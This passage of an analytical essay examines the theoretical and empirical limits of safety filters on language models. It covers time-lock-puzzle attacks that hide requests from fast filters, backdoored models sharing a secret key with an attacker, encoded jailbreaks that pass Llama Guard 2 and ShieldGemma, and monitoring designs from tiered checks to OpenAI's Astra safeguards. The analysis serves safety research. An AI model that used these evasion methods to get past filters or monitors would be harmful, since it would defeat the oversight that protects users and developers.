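for every sufficiently fast filter, where ε is negligibly small. A threshold that stops 1% of ordinary prompts stops about 1% of the hidden requests, whatever its score measures. The earlier limit on detectors needed the two kinds of text to have nearly the same distribution. Here the distributions can differ, and a slower filter could find the difference.

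Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the conference version of the paper, state the conditions more fully:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, and so do one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe both. A large quantum computer would break the 1996 puzzle, but newer designs may survive one.
- The filter runs much faster than the model. The usual gap is between t steps and t raised to some power below 1. If that power were one half, a model that can take 10¹² steps would be out of reach for filters limited to about 10⁶.
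- Ordinary prompts vary enough to hide the puzzle. With an n of 2,048 bits and about 20 reasonable choices for each token, the puzzle alone would need a prompt of nearly 1,000 tokens.
- The filter's designer can query the model but can't see inside it.

The earlier paper also shows, under weaker assumptions, that an attacker who shares a secret key with the model can defeat much slower filters. This attack requires a model that was set up to help the attacker from the start, for instance because whoever trained it planted the key.

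Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that edit a prompt instead of rejecting it. If some text watermark can survive a class of edits, the hidden request survives them too, so a defence that lightly paraphrases prompts faces the same limit in the worst case.

They prove that a filter on answers can fail even if it takes more time than the model. The theorem concerns harm that nobody can recognise quickly, such as when a business plan's damage appears only years later. They note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem is no reason to abandon filters that check answers for known dangerous instructions.

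### How much the worst case matters

The theorem shows that some model exists for which every fast filter fails, but not that the filter on a particular chatbot fails. One objection is that nobody would build the model in the proof, and Ball and colleagues concede that it may be contrived.

They reply that a filter imposed from outside, by a regulator for example, has to work on any model, including one whose inner workings the regulator can't inspect. That is a good reply to the claim that a filter makes every model safe, but it has less force against a company that trains its own model and can check whether it obeys hidden instructions. They also cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016 through a flaw that experts had thought was only theoretical. This example shows that weaknesses that seem contrived are sometimes exploited, but it doesn't show how often.

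In experiments added to the conference version, Ball and colleagues found that 34% of 1,097 published jailbreak prompts passed Llama Guard 2 and 79% passed ShieldGemma, a smaller filter from Google. After they encoded the prompts in five simple ways, 66% to 88% passed Llama Guard 2 and 78% to 92% passed ShieldGemma.

The results with encoded prompts resemble the theorem, since a capable model may decode text that a small filter can't read. But the encodings were simple enough for a filter to learn, whereas no amount of training would help a filter in the theorem. The results with unencoded prompts provide little evidence about a gap in computing power, because Llama Guard 2, with 8 billion parameters, was larger than two of the three models it protected.

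Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues used a related attack to get Google's Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat to answer encoded requests. According to Ball and colleagues, the attack defeated safety measures inside the models. If so, moving the safety check into the model, as Ball and colleagues recommend, does not solve the problem on its own.

Some summaries of the theorem claim more than the proof shows. The conference paper concludes that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that any safety system with fewer computational resources than the model will always be vulnerable. The proof covers filters that are much weaker than the model, so it doesn't rule out a filter that uses a tenth of the model's computation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*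 (2026) stays closer to the theorem, citing it as a barrier to monitoring that holds for specially constructed models.

### The July 2026 extension

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, ask whether safety training and filters together can reduce harmful answers to zero. They call training "support-preserving" if every answer the model could give before, including any harmful one, remains possible afterwards, however unlikely. They argue that a filter that can query the model at most q times cannot bring the rate of harmful answers below some positive constant.

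The argument for this limit works only for filters that must return one of the model's own answers. A filter that can abstain could refuse everything and have a harmful rate of zero. The constant in the limit could also be too small to matter. The paper only sketches its proofs, and one sketch derives a rate of m/d where the theorem states d/m.

In experiments by Dutt and colleagues, a filter sampled up to 64 answers to each adversarial prompt and returned the one that looked least risky. For the small model Llama 3.2 3B, the rate of harmful answers fell from 42% with one sample to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For a Nemotron model with 120 billion parameters, it fell from 24% to 12% and 9% at the same sample counts. They interpret the levelling off as a "harm floor".

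A weak filter is a simpler explanation. If each of the 64 answers independently had a 42% chance of being harmful, the chance that all of them were harmful would be about 10⁻²⁴, so a filter that could recognise a harmless answer would almost always have one to return. The remaining failures must come from prompts that nearly always produce harmful answers or from a filter that ranks answers badly. Both the filter and the test for harmful answers used keywords. Dutt and colleagues say that their floors are not definitive lower bounds. Their experiments are stronger evidence that sampling more answers cannot make up for a poor score than that every filter has a floor. A system able to abstain could have declined to answer when all 64 answers looked risky.

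### Sending suspicious inputs to a slower check

A threshold doesn't need to be as accurate if crossing it leads to a closer look instead of a refusal. Jain and colleagues suggested this for perplexity thresholds, and Anthropic's newer classifiers work this way.

Suppose the first check uses 1 unit of computation per prompt and a slower, more accurate check uses 100. The developer sets t low enough to flag 10% of legitimate prompts, which is far too many to refuse, so flagged prompts go to the slow check. The system then uses an average of 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11 units per legitimate prompt, compared with 100 if every prompt went to the slow check. If the slow check wrongly refuses 1% of the legitimate prompts it receives, the system refuses 0.1% of all legitimate prompts. The real figure would probably be higher, because flagged prompts are unusual.

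Adding a second check also lowers detection, because the system stops an attack only if both checks catch it. If the first catches 95% of copied attacks and the second catches 90% of those, the system stops 85.5%. If an adaptive attacker keeps every prompt below t, none of them reach the slow check. The hidden requests in the proof by Ball and colleagues would reach it 10% of the time, as often as ordinary prompts. The second check makes false alarms less harmful and allows a stricter t, but attacks that stay below t still don't get a proper examination.

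A provider could cover part of this gap by also sending a random 2% of the unflagged prompts to the slow check, for about 2 more units per prompt. Someone who sends 100 attacks below t would then have an 84% chance of being caught at least once. Many of the attacks would succeed before that, so random checks are better suited to discovering a campaign than to preventing individual harmful answers.

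### How OpenAI words its claims

OpenAI's 2026 documents make claims about whole systems, of which filters are one part. The company published *Path to Astra* in September 2026 to prepare for the release of GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated as having critical cybersecurity capability. *Path to Astra* describes several layers of safeguards, including training the model to refuse, classifiers that monitor the system, and later detection of misuse. It concludes that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The wording follows OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which makes sufficiently minimizing that risk the condition for releasing a highly capable model.

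A standard based on risk suits a layered defence, since no single layer has to stop every attack. It also makes the claim hard for outsiders to test, because they would need to know how much each layer contributes and how much risk is acceptable.

The announcement gives one result on misuse. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These figures measure the models' own refusals, not a threshold, but a developer might quote the same kind of figure for a threshold. The announcement gives the models, the subject and the date, but not how many requests the set contains, whether anyone adapted them to Astra, or how many harmless requests Astra refused in the same test. OpenAI promised that the system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, would give more detail on its safeguard testing.

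The number of attempts also matters. The share of requests that Astra did not refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%, nearly a fivefold improvement. But an attacker who tried ten times, with an 8.5% chance each time, could still succeed at least once up to 59% of the time, which is the rate if the attempts are independent.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which came out with the model two days later, calls Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor. This comparison can be true even if determined attackers still succeed. The evidence includes regression tests, which replay jailbreaks from earlier rounds, and new automated attacks. The regression tests are static, so they support a claim about copied attacks. The new attacks could support a claim about adaptive attacks if OpenAI stated what the attacker knew and how many queries it was allowed. OpenAI is also working with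 other companies on a common system for rating jailbreaks, which might make such details easier to compare.

Two features of the release reduce its reliance on any single threshold. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, so the stricter rule doesn't affect honest users with other accounts. When the monitor for unauthorised actions by the model pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, it may prompt the user to review the action before the task continues. If a program calls the model directly, the task stops instead, so a false alarm does more damage.

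A safety case could connect a threshold's measured performance to a claim about the whole system. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, describes safety cases as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It calls them an aspiration, and its guidelines cover training runs, not filters on a public service. In a safety case for a filter, the precise claim about attack set, traffic and attacker knowledge would be one piece of evidence, and the developer would also have to explain which other layer handles the attacks the filter misses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, calls this layering "defense in depth" and lists blocking safeguards alongside model training, isolation and monitoring.

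Ball and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires an effective risk management system for high-risk uses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes how the company's practices fit the Act's code of practice for general-purpose models and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. A duty to manage risk does not specify what false positive rate to accept or which attackers to test against, so the developer still has to choose and state the threat model.
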